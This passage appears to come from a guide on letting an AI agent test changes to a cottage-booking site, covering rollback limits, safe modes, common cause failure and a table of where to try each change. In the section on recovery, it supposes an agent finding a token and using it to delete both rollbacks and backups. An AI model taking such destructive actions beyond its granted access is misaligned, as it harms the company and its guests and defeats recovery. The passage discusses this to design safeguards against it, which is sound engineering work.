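If the company can tolerate a slow page for 15 minutes, and rolling back takes 4 minutes and pausing bookings takes 1, then the trial can last 10 minutes. To run a longer trial, the agent has to make the rollback faster or the trial less harmful.

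### When the rollback fails

If the rollback fails, the agent should stop in a state the company has already chosen rather than improvise on a half-restored system. Open Security Architecture also reproduces NIST's control CP-12, under which a system enters a safe mode with restricted operations when it detects certain conditions. In the cottage company's safe mode, the site would accept no bookings and send no payments, but guests could still read their door codes.

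The system should keep the bookings made since the trial began and a log of the failed rollback, because whoever repairs it will need both. It shouldn't simply run the rollback again, because that could refund a deposit twice.

A company can't assume that a complicated system will fail safely by itself. The first edition of IEC 61508 (1998) deliberately avoided the concept of fail-safe. According to CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2001), the concept may be valuable for fairly simple systems with well-defined failure modes, but many systems under the standard are more complex. The 2010 edition does accept fail-safe designs if they meet its other requirements. A booking site with an AI agent working on it is complex and unpredictable, so the company should test its safe mode as well as its rollback.

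### Recovery the agent can't reach

PocketOS lost its backups along with its data because both were on the same volume. Safety engineers call this a *common cause failure*, in which one event disables several things at once. ISO's example is two control units in the same compartment of a car, which both fail when water gets in.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards understates the risk of losing both if a single cause can disable them. Suppose the rollback and the backup each fail once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 trials. But if the agent finds a token once in 1,000 trials and uses it to destroy both, both will fail at least ten times as often as the company expected.

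The agent should be able to start a rollback, but its credentials shouldn't let it delete snapshots, edit the undo log, extend the timer or end the safe mode. The recovery software should run on another machine under another account, so that a crash or a leaked token on the agent's side doesn't disable it.

Checks can also fail from a common cause. Another of ISO's examples is a system with two temperature sensors that switches to a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail in the same way, their readings still agree, so the system keeps running. Similarly, a second instance of the agent's model that reviews a trial may make the same mistake as the agent, which is another reason to have ordinary software measure the result.

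### Which way to try which change

For most changes, the agent should start with a copy and go to the live system only for what the copy can't tell it.

| What-if | Where to try it | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Does the migration script convert every booking? | On a copy | The copy includes everything the script depends on and can't reach the live system. |
| Which of five scripts is fastest? | On a separate copy for each | The copies don't share databases, queues or quotas. |
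| How does the new layout perform with real customers? | In a live trial, after a copy | The way back keeps later bookings, and a timer outside the agent ends the trial. |
| Will a restart fix a fault that appears only on the live site? | In a live trial | The site is already failing, and the restart can't damage the bookings. |
| Would a third server have prevented Saturday's outage? | By prediction, from a causal model | Somebody recorded Saturday's load, or the agent can infer it. |
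| What else would change if the company charged in euros? | By prediction, from known facts | Each conclusion keeps its assumption label. |
| What will another company's website do after the next click? | By prediction | The click has no lasting effect if the prediction is wrong. |
| Would these guests accept Ivy Cottage? | No trial; ask them | The company is happy to have asked, whatever it decides. |
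| Does a real refund reach this guest's card? | No trial; refund only if the company has decided to | The refund waits in an outbox until then. |
| What happens if the agent deletes the volume that holds the backups? | On a copy, never live | Software outside the agent has confirmed that it is a copy. |
| What does this command do, when the agent can't tell where it is? | No trial if the command could do harm | The agent treats any unmarked system as live. |
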